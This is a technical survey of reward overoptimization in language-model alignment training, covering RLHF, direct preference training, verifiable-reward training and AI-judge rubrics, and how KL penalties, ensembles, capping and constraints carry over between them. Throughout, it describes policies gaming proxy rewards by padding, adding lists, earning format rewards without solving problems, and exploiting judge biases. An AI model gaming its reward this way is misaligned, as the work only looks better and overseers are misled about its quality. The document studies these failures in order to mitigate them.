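# Which reward-overoptimization mitigations carry over from RLHF to other alignment training methods

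## Overoptimization and the four training methods

Reward overoptimization occurs when the score that a language model is trained to maximize keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. It arises after pretraining, when developers train the model further to make its answers more helpful, accurate or safe. The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for anything that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the actions are responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the policy $\pi$ gives each response a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$. Developers usually keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, called the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and measure how much the policy has changed from it.

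The true reward is the quality developers want, such as how well a summary serves its reader. No program can compute it directly, so training maximizes a proxy reward instead. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) applies both terms to training with learned reward models, rule-based checks and language-model judges. To check whether a proxy still works, researchers have to estimate the true reward with a stronger or independent measure, often human evaluators or a larger model.

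Suppose a developer rewards a summarizer for length, expecting longer summaries to leave out less. At first, the policy goes from writing one sentence to three, and readers learn more. With further training, it fills the summaries with repetition, which raises the score but gives readers less per line. Overoptimization begins when the score keeps rising but the summaries stop getting better.

Real reward models contain a milder form of this bias. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When the edit shortened the summary, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4 percent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6 percent of the time. The same team also optimized policies increasingly hard against an earlier version of its reward model. Labelers liked the results better at first,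 then worse, until the reward model's scores were inversely related to their preferences. Length need not explain that whole decline, but *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, 2023) found in three settings that reward gains came largely from longer responses, and that a reward for length alone reproduced most of the measured improvement. The second finding suggests that the evaluations used in place of true reward may have favored length too.

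Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the effect cheap to measure by replacing human labelers with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. As training against a proxy continued, the gold model's score rose and then fell. Much of the later evidence on countermeasures relies on this design, which has the obvious weakness of using a model in place of people.

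### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on good example responses, and the result usually becomes the reference policy. Next, the fine-tuned model generates two responses to each prompt, people mark the better one, and developers fit a reward model $r$ to these choices. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ for prompt $x$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of 2 for $y_1$ gives about 88 percent. In the last stage, the policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability toward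 the high scorers before the updated policy generates the next batch.

The proxy in RLHF is the reward model's score, and training constantly applies it to responses generated after people did the labeling. The labelers can be wrong, or at least inconsistent. In the summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed with one another on only 73 percent of comparisons. The reward model can also be wrong where its labels were right, especially on responses unlike any it learned from. Training makes this worse than ordinary prediction error because it moves the policy toward responses that score high, including those that do so by mistake.

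For this reason developers charge the policy for its distance from the reference policy. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In words, it is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes each response than the reference policy does:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

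Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a concise summary and a padded one, and the reference policy gives them probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If training moves the policy to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.8)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.2)\approx 0.22$ nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If training moves the policy to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is about 0.83 nats. Real prompts have far too many possible responses to sum over, so developers sample responses from the policy and average the log ratios.

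RLHF then maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty, with a coefficient $\beta$ that sets the price of distance:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The optimal policy is proportional to the reference policy times $\exp(r/\beta)$, and $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Lambert calls this policy the "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10* of his post-training course. In the example of the two summaries, suppose a faulty reward model gives the padded one 1 point and the concise one 0. The reference policy's odds of padding are one to four, and the optimal policy multiplies them by $\exp(1/\beta)$. With $\beta=5$, the padded summary's probability rises only from 20 to 23 percent. With $\beta=1$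 it reaches 40 percent, and with $\beta=0.36$ about 80 percent. The penalty contains no information about which summary is better. It would limit the effect of a deserved point just as much, so its value depends on reward errors being more common far from the reference policy than near it.

Gao and colleagues plotted overoptimization against the same distance. The gold score under reinforcement learning followed $d\,(a-b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. They also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which samples $n$ responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for a comparable amount of optimization. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. A KL limit that worked in one method may therefore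 not work in another.

The sensible KL distance also depends on how much data the reward was fitted to. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyzed a simplified model in which true rewards are independent Gaussian draws. The best attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of labeled comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget, so ten times as many comparisons raise the useful budget by only about 2.3 nats. Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, fit the formula closely. The formula can't be used to set a budget for rewards that aren't fitted to comparisons, such as unit tests.

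### Direct preference training

Direct preference training uses the same kind of labeled pairs and drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues obtained it by solving the equation for $\pi^*$ for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. The remaining term, $\beta$ times the log ratio of policy to reference probability, is the implicit reward. Developers can fit it to the labels by changing the policy directly. Training raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the rejected one. DPO and IPO, two common versions, use different loss functions to do this.

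In DPO, the proxy is the implicit reward, which is a property of the policy itself. Standard DPO does not generate or score new responses during training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) classes DPO as offline because its pairs come from the initial fine-tuned model, whereas RLHF algorithms learn from the current policy's responses. The labels can be wrong, whether they come from people or from a language model following written instructions. Errors can also arise from poor coverage, when the pairs leave out some kinds of response that the policy might come to produce.

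*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) illustrates the coverage problem with a prompt that has three possible responses. The data contain one label ranking $y_1$ above $y_2$, one ranking $y_2$ above $y_1$, and none involving $y_3$. If the reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, any trained policy that also does so minimizes the DPO loss. One such policy gives each of them 50 percent, and another gives each of them 1 percent and puts 98 percent on the unlabeled $y_3$. Language has vastly more possible responses than any dataset has pairs, so the loss leaves much of the policy undetermined in the same way.

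The same paper reports overoptimization in experiments with summarizers of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained with three preference losses and evaluated by GPT-4. As the policy moved further from the reference, quality generally rose and then fell, much as in RLHF, although the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. The cause is different, however. In RLHF the policy finds responses that a reward model overrates, whereas with these losses probability can shift to responses that never received a reward score.

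### Verifiable-reward training

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a method that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. A program checks each of the policy's responses and assigns a fixed reward to those that pass and zero to those that fail. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists symbolic checking of mathematics, unit tests for code, proof checkers, database lookups and the outcome of games as verification methods.

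Many such runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*. The policy writes several responses to one prompt, and each response gets a group-normalized advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The advantage sets how strongly the update raises or lowers that response's probability. If one of four responses passes a check worth 1 point, it gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the others get about −0.6 each. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the reward has no effect on the update.

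The proxy here is the check's verdict, and training queries it on every new response, as in RLHF. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* names the absence of reward-model error as the method's main advantage and lists only one remaining failure, wrong solutions that pass the check. That failure matters most for overoptimization because training reinforces it, but the account is slightly incomplete. Checks also reject correct answers written in unexpected notation. As Ackermann and colleagues describe, many checks add a separate reward for the required format, and a policy can earn that reward without solving the problem.

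The tests or the answer key can therefore be wrong, and so can the program that extracts the answer. A reward model's errors tend to appear on outputs unlike its training data, but a unit test has no training data, so its gaps don't depend on that distance. The reference policy may already produce outputs that exploit a gap occasionally, in which case keeping the trained policy close to the reference policy gives no protection.

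### Training on an AI judge's scores

When no program can check an answer, as with medical advice or an essay, developers may have another language model, an AI judge, score it. The judge often works from a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a common recipe in which the judge grades each criterion separately and the reward is the weighted fraction of criteria that the response satisfies. Training otherwise works as in RLHF. The policy writes new responses, the judge scores them, and the algorithm updates the policy, with the judge's score as the proxy.

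*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes that score as a sum:

$$J(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+B(y)+\epsilon$$

Here $B$ represents the judge's biases, such as a preference for long or flattering responses, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Repeated grading reduces $\epsilon$ but not $B$. Overoptimization in this setting is training that increases $B$. The size of $B$ depends on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) held the rubric fixed and found that the choice of judge changed the trained policy.

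Even a perfect judge would not correct faults in the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judge errors from rubric errors. In the first kind of failure, the training judge marks criteria as met when a panel of three stronger judges does not. In the second, the rubric omits something important. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. A better judge reduced the first problem but did not eliminate the second.

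The literature does not clearly separate verifiable rewards from rewards given by a language-model judge. Ackermann and colleagues count a language model that compares an answer with the known solution as a verifier, but one of their runs suggests that it behaves more like a judge. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics with rewards from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that could see the correct answer, and true reward still collapsed.

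### When a mitigation carries over

Researchers designed five mitigations around RLHF's reward models: KL penalties, ensembles of reward models, deductions for uncertain scores, caps on high scores, and constraints with automatically adjusted weights. All five can be implemented in other methods in some form, but that is weak evidence that they will help. A mitigation carries over only if the error it guards against exists in the new method and developers can measure the quantity it uses.

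A training method can meet some of these requirements but not others. With verifiable rewards, developers can compute the KL divergence as easily as in RLHF, but a unit test isn't learned from data, so it has no familiar region for the KL penalty to keep the policy in. Direct preference training does have problems with unfamiliar responses, but it has no separate reward models whose disagreement could flag them unless developers train some for this purpose. With AI judges, developers can easily measure disagreement by asking several of them, but judges that all use the same rubric can agree completely about a response whose fault the rubric doesn't mention.

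## The five mitigations in RLHF and what each assumes

Most of the evidence for the five mitigations dates from 2022 to 2024, when researchers worked with policies of at most several billion parameters and often with much smaller reward models. Their figures and settings are now outdated, but the assumptions behind the mitigations are still relevant. Each mitigation works only if the reward model's errors have a particular property, and some of these studies, along with later ones, found cases where the errors lacked that property.

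### KL penalties

Gao and colleagues tested whether RLHF's standard KL penalty improves true reward. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, using several penalty coefficients, and plotted the gold score against the KL distance. All the runs fell on the same curve. A larger coefficient made a run settle at a shorter distance but didn't raise the gold score at any given distance. It did raise the proxy score, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues compared the effect to early stopping and left the penalty out of their other experiments, but warned that the result might be sensitive to hyperparameters.

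If the penalty acts like early stopping, how much it helps depends on where it stops the run. The fitted curve for reinforcement learning, $d\,(a-b\log d)$, peaks at a KL divergence of $d^2=\exp(2a/b-2)$. A ratio $a/b$ of 2.5 puts the peak at about 20 nats, and a ratio of 3 puts it at about 55. In these experiments, $a$ hardly changed with the size of the reward model, while $b$ fell as the reward model grew, so a larger reward model allowed much more optimization before the peak. Policy size mattered less, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameter policies peaking at almost the same KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues later found that the same curve fits direct preference training.

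Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score after the peak mainly to the reward model's errors on responses outside its training distribution, which a KL penalty can limit. Random noise in the reward model would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy then has an expected true reward 1 point above average. Selecting harder on the proxy would therefore still raise the true reward on average, by half as much as the proxy score.

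That protection depends on how large the reward errors can get. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty can fail completely when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the reference policy produces a worthless response with a faulty score of 1,000 once in a million samples. Raising its frequency to 1 percent adds about 10 points to the average proxy reward and only 0.08 nats of KL divergence. If another worthless response scores a million and appears once in a trillion samples, the policy can gain the same 10 points by producing it once in 100,000 samples, which adds about 0.00015 nats. With increasingly extreme errors of this kind, a policy can reach any proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in true reward.

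Light tails rule this out. If the probability of a score fell exponentially, a response scoring 1,000 might have probability $e^{-1000}$, and producing it 1 percent of the time would add about 10 nats of KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if error is light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true reward without limit.

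Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. The scores of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on random text looked roughly normal, as did those of the 7-billion-parameter Starling model on text from a Llama chat model. Starling's scores on random text were harder to interpret. A search for high-scoring token sequences also found no way to gain much reward with little KL divergence. Producing the best sequence 1 percent of the time would have required 13.35 nats and added less than 0.03 points. The catastrophic case therefore probably doesn't explain the overoptimization in existing experiments, though it could arise with rewards that developers use in future. Kwa and colleagues' positive result offers little reassurance, because it assumes that errors are independent of quality, and they doubt that this holds in practice.

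A KL penalty therefore assumes that the reference policy rarely produces responses that exploit the reward, and that the reward model is accurate on the responses the reference policy does produce. The second assumption may not hold. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that preference data generally come from a source other than the reference policy. The trained policy can then be close to the reference policy and still be far from the data the reward model learned from.

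More recently, Ackermann and colleagues argued that a KL penalty also limits how much the policy can learn, and they replaced it with a penalty on the squared norm of the policy gradient. This favors policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change slightly, because they expect that exploits tend to be narrow peaks in the reward. In RLHF, they reported a higher win rate than with a KL penalty, as judged by a GPT model. Their theory covers only narrow peaks, and they didn't show that the method avoids broad regions where the reward is wrong.

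### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Some of a reward model's errors come from chance, such as its random starting weights or the order of its training examples. An ensemble reduces these errors by training several reward models and combining their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ of a response:

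$$r_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i,\qquad r_{\text{worst}}=\min_i r_i,\qquad r_{\text{unc}}=r_{\text{mean}}-\gamma\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i\,(r_i-r_{\text{mean}})^2$$

The last formula, an uncertainty penalty, subtracts the variance of the members' scores, weighted by $\gamma$, so a response loses reward when the members disagree about it.

Suppose five reward models give a padded summary scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give a concise summary 1.5. The padded summary has the higher mean, 2 against 1.5, because of one faulty model. Under the worst-case score, the concise summary wins, 1.5 to 1. The variance of the padded summary's scores is 4, so an uncertainty penalty with $\gamma=0.5$ reduces its reward to 0. But if all five models had given the padded summary a 6, it would have won under all three formulas.

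Coste and colleagues tested these formulas in a version of the gold-model design. A 7-billion-parameter reward model labeled the comparisons, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers. They trained five proxy reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, and optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against them. In best-of-$n$ sampling with 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with noisy ones. Optimizing the worst-case or uncertainty-penalized score showed no overoptimization even with 12,500 samples per prompt, but optimizing the mean led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

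Coste and colleagues also ran a harder test, using reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual RLHF algorithm of the time. Worst-case and uncertainty-penalized scores reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 0.2, which significantly lowered the final gold score. As expected, the uncertainty penalty also limited disagreement among the ensemble members. With noisy labels, their variance grew by only about 20 percent under the penalty, compared with about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized the mean.

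All of these members started from the same pretrained model, which limits how differently they can err. Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much this matters by pretraining the T5 language model five times from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. These models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out data but diverged under optimization. When two 3-billion-parameter models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they made the same choice 57 percent of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40 percent if they didn't.

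Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning the benefit depended on the size of the reward models. In best-of-64 sampling on summaries, with members' scores averaged, the separately pretrained ensemble won 90.0 percent of comparisons against the initial policy. The ensemble that varied only in fine-tuning won 87.3 percent, and the average single reward model won 85.3 percent. In reinforcement learning with the weakest KL penalty and 770-million-parameter reward models, the evaluator's average scores for the resulting summaries were 2.04 for separate pretraining, 1.56 for separate fine-tuning and 1.43 for a single model. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the two kinds of ensemble scored almost the same, at 2.37 and 2.36, against 1.73 for a single model.

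Eisenstein and colleagues found that the more cautious formulas helped less than Coste and colleagues had reported. The different ways of combining scores performed similarly, and the plain mean was usually at or near the top. Subtracting the standard deviation or taking the minimum did slightly better only with smaller reward models on summarization, where chance errors were probably larger. Formulas that compare individual scores, such as the minimum or median, also need an extra step. The Bradley–Terry model fixes only the differences between scores, so two equally good reward models can use different zero points for the same prompt, which makes comparing their scores meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the reward models' training that pulled the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

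Even the separately pretrained ensembles shared some errors, and the policies exploited them. In the helpfulness data, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected responses contained a list. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses did. Summaries became twice as long when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual consistency. In each case the individual reward models pushed the policy the same way, so averaging them made no difference. Coste and colleagues had reached a more optimistic conclusion, but their labels came from a reward model, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for the helpfulness and summary-quality tasks.

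The evaluation can miss the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues mostly scored policies with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same data as the models in the ensemble. When they used a separate language model that hadn't been trained on these preferences, they found more overoptimization.

An uncertainty penalty requires diverse ensemble members and also assumes that they disagree where the reward is wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it for responses far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Optimization moves the policy toward those distant responses. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores from the ensemble alone cannot reveal an error that all members share. They also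 cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, which found that the estimated uncertainty of language reward models was only weakly related to their error.

Another objection to ensembles is that every member needs memory and computation while the policy trains. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, therefore looked for an uncertainty estimate that needs less of both and that developers could add to any trained reward model. The estimate still has to be high where the reward is wrong, and Eisenstein and colleagues expect other methods to miss the same kinds of errors as ensembles if they don't account for distance from the training data.

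### Reward capping

Capping leaves the reward model alone and changes what the policy gains from a high score. The simplest version replaces $r$ with $\min(r,c)$, so that scores above a ceiling $c$ earn nothing extra. Smoother versions use a function that levels off. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a sigmoid of the difference between a response's score and the score of a reference response to the same prompt:

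$$r_{\text{capped}}=\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$$

The reward is the Bradley–Terry probability that the policy's response is better than the reference response. Increasing the policy's lead in score from 0 to 2 points adds 0.38 to the reward, but increasing it from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02, so training does little to push the policy toward extreme scores.

Capping may also be useful when the scores are accurate. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal et al., 2024) argues that improving an already good response is worth less than improving a poor one, which raw Bradley–Terry scores ignore. The paper instead uses the log-sigmoid of the score relative to the reference. Raising that relative score from −2 to 0 adds about 1.43 to the reward, while raising it from 2 to 4 adds about 0.11.

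Fu and colleagues compared several transformations by training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO on about 33,000 examples, with a KL coefficient of 0.005. Another language model then judged each policy's responses to AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, against those of the model before reinforcement learning. In the table below, a win rate of 50 percent means no improvement. The win rates include a correction for response length, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the reward.

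| Transformation | Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | $r$ | 0.1% |
| Standardizing | $(r-\mu)/s$ | 0.03% |
| Clipping | $r$, limited to the range from $\mu-s$ to $\mu+s$ | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | $\log\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}}^{(0.85)})$, with the 85th percentile of reference scores | 47.6% |
| Min–max scaling | $(r-r_{\min})/(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$, with the running extremes | 67.0% |
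| Sigmoid | $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ | 70.8% |

Clipping failed as badly as using the raw reward. A likely reason is that this version moves its limits with the running mean, so the ceiling rises with the policy's scores. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues used fixed ceilings and found that lower ones reduced overoptimization. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect.

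They conclude that a reward should be bounded and should rise quickly before leveling off. The table supports the bound better than it supports the leveling off. Min–max scaling keeps the reward between 0 and 1 without leveling off, and it did nearly as well as the sigmoid. The log-sigmoid levels off but has no lower bound, and the policy trained with it ended slightly below where it started. The comparison also included a single reward model made by averaging the weights of five, which takes less compute than an ensemble. It reached 60.7 percent without any capping, so improving the reward model also helped, though less than the best caps.

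Some of the sigmoid's benefit may come from stabilizing PPO's critic, a second network that predicts future reward, rather than from countering reward errors. Large, variable rewards make that prediction harder, and poor predictions lead to erratic policy updates. Fu and colleagues found a smaller benefit with GRPO, which has no critic, and they take this as evidence that stabilizing the critic matters. A developer who uses the sigmoid with an algorithm that has no critic should therefore expect a smaller gain.

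The benefit also varied between models. On a second dataset, Fu and colleagues found that ordinary PPO collapsed with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and that the sigmoid prevented this. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no obvious collapse with either reward. The sigmoid also did little to improve the best checkpoint. It mainly kept later checkpoints good for longer, so stopping at the right moment matters less. Two of the researchers checked the judge by rating 200 pairs themselves. One preferred the trained policy in 70.0 percent of pairs and the other in 71.5 percent, close to the judge's 68.5 percent.

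Capping assumes that exploits show up as extreme scores, and it protects against them when they do. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case, because no rare response can then score a million points. But the bound has to apply to each response. If developers cap only the policy's average reward, a heavy-tailed error still lets the policy easily reach that cap with a few extremely high-scoring responses.

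Many exploits are less conspicuous. Suppose a reward model gives a concise reference summary 0 points and a padded summary 1 point. The sigmoid shrinks the padded summary's lead from 1 to 0.23, but the padded summary still scores higher, and enough optimization will make it the usual output. A cap that never decreases as the score rises can shrink or erase the difference between two responses, but it can't reverse their order.

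### Constrained optimization

A fixed KL coefficient sets the price of distance and lets the optimizer decide how far to go. Constrained optimization sets the limit and lets the price adjust. The limit can apply to KL divergence, response length or anything else that developers can measure. If $C(\pi)$ is that quantity and $c$ is its limit, the problem is to maximize expected reward while keeping $C(\pi)\le c$. The standard approach combines both into one expression, the Lagrangian:

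$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}[\,r(x,y)\,]-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-c\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

Training updates the policy to increase $L$ and the weight $\lambda$ to decrease it. After each batch, $\lambda$ rises if the policy is over the limit and falls if it is under, but never below zero. If the policy stays under the limit without a penalty, $\lambda$ eventually falls to zero and the penalty disappears.

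The two summaries from the previous section show how a KL constraint differs from a fixed penalty. The reference policy pads 20 percent of the time, and the reward model gives padding 1 undeserved point. A KL limit of 0.22 nats allows the policy to pad half the time, and $\lambda$ settles at about 0.72. A fixed coefficient of 0.72 would produce the same policy. If a new reward model gave padding 2 points, the policy with the fixed coefficient would pad 80 percent of the time. With the constraint, $\lambda$ would double to about 1.44 and the policy would still pad half the time.

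RLHF developers have used a simple form of this for years. Kwa and colleagues describe the common practice of adjusting β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. In 2024, Moskovitz and colleagues went further with a method that, according to Fu and colleagues, limits optimization to the region where the reward model is reliable.

Holding a quantity at its limit doesn't make the remaining optimization safe. Kwa and colleagues suspect that, with heavy-tailed errors, a policy at a fixed KL limit would end up with almost no improvement in true reward. At the limit, the policy can still increase proxy reward by making its exploits more extreme, but it must then reduce KL elsewhere. Giving up real quality would lower proxy reward less than exploiting less often would. They support this with a toy model rather than an experiment.

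The method also assumes that developers can find the right limit. KL divergence and length are easy to measure, but finding the value at which the proxy stops tracking true reward is much harder, because someone has to evaluate true reward on both sides of it. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" could locate the peak because it used a gold model to stand in for true reward, and even there the peak moved with the size of the proxy reward model and the amount of its training data.

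### A checklist of assumptions

These assumptions are the ones to check before using a mitigation with another training method.

| Mitigation | Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | The reference is trustworthy: it rarely produces exploits, and the reward is accurate on its responses. | The reference already exploits the reward, or the reward's errors have nothing to do with distance from it. |
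| Ensemble | Members err differently. | Shared pretraining, data or instructions give every member the same bias. |
| Uncertainty penalty | Disagreement tracks error. | Members agree on bad responses, or disagree about good but unusual ones. |
| Reward capping | Exploits show as extreme scores. | A bad response scores only slightly higher than a good one. |
| Constrained optimization | Limits can be measured. | Developers can measure the constrained quantity but don't know at what value the proxy stops working. |

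## Setting the KL coefficient in direct preference training

DPO keeps the coefficient β from RLHF but puts it inside the loss function instead of using it to multiply a separate KL term. There, β scales how far training separates the two responses in each labeled pair. Raising β usually keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, as in RLHF, but doesn't ensure this for responses outside the data, where DPO's overoptimization problem starts.

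### From the RLHF solution to the DPO loss

The RLHF solution gives DPO its implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Training fits this reward to pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ by minimizing the negative log probability of the labels:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\,[\log\sigma(\beta m)],\qquad m=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

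The margin $m$ is zero at the start, when the policy is a copy of the reference policy, and training increases it. The slope of the loss is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, which shrinks in magnitude as $\beta m$ grows. At $\beta m=2$, the policy's implicit rewards predict the label with 88 percent probability, and the slope is about a quarter of its initial size. With β = 0.5, this happens at a margin of 4 nats, when the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one have risen by a factor of about 55. With β = 0.05, the margin must reach 40 nats, which is an enormous change in odds but averages only 0.4 nats per token over two responses of 50 tokens each.

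If every label for a pair agrees, the push never reaches zero, so β alone doesn't determine where the policy ends up. The length of training matters too. (IPO differs here, because its loss aims for a fixed, finite margin.)

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain what became of the KL penalty by expanding the loss around $m=0$. For DPO, the expansion is:

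$$L_{\text{DPO}}\approx\log 2-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[m]+\frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\mathbb{E}[m^2]$$

The middle term favors large margins and the last term penalizes them, with the last term's relative weight growing with β. If the pairs came from the current policy, the gradient of the last term would be proportional to that of the KL divergence. But DPO uses pairs collected before training, so this holds only while the policy is close to the reference policy. In an example with four possible responses, the two gradients agreed well at high β but diverged at low β, where they could point in opposite directions. The last term therefore fails as a substitute for a KL penalty when the policy moves far from the reference policy, which is when developers most need one.

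### How quality changes with β

The main evidence is still the summarization study by Rafailov and colleagues, which used Pythia, an open family of language models. They trained each model size on about 92,000 pairs of summaries from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts, using three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven values of β for each. The SLiC loss is zero once $\beta m$ reaches 1. They measured win rates against the dataset's own summaries of 256 held-out posts.

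Win rates peaked and began to fall soonest with low values of β and small models. At the lowest values of β, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data, and then quality fell while the KL divergence kept rising. The 1-billion-parameter models moved further from the reference policy at the same β and began to decline almost immediately. A check with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data gave similar curves for DPO and SLiC.

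Longer summaries explained only part of the problem. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter runs, win rates at a given KL divergence changed, but they still declined, and the decline may have worsened. Length also explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models than in larger ones, so a pilot run on a small model may overstate the effect of length.

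The usual training metrics don't reveal the decline. Among policies of the same size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking labeled pairs had a clear relationship with the win rate. The probability of the preferred responses is also a poor indicator, because it fell during training along with that of the rejected ones, while win rates first improved and then got worse. If both responses in a pair become less likely, other responses must become more likely, and those may have no labels.

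### Where the probability goes

The loss is easy to work out for Rafailov and colleagues' three-response example, with its contradictory labels on $y_1$ and $y_2$ and none on $y_3$. If $m$ is the margin of $y_1$ over $y_2$, the two labels contribute

$$-\log\sigma(\beta m)-\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

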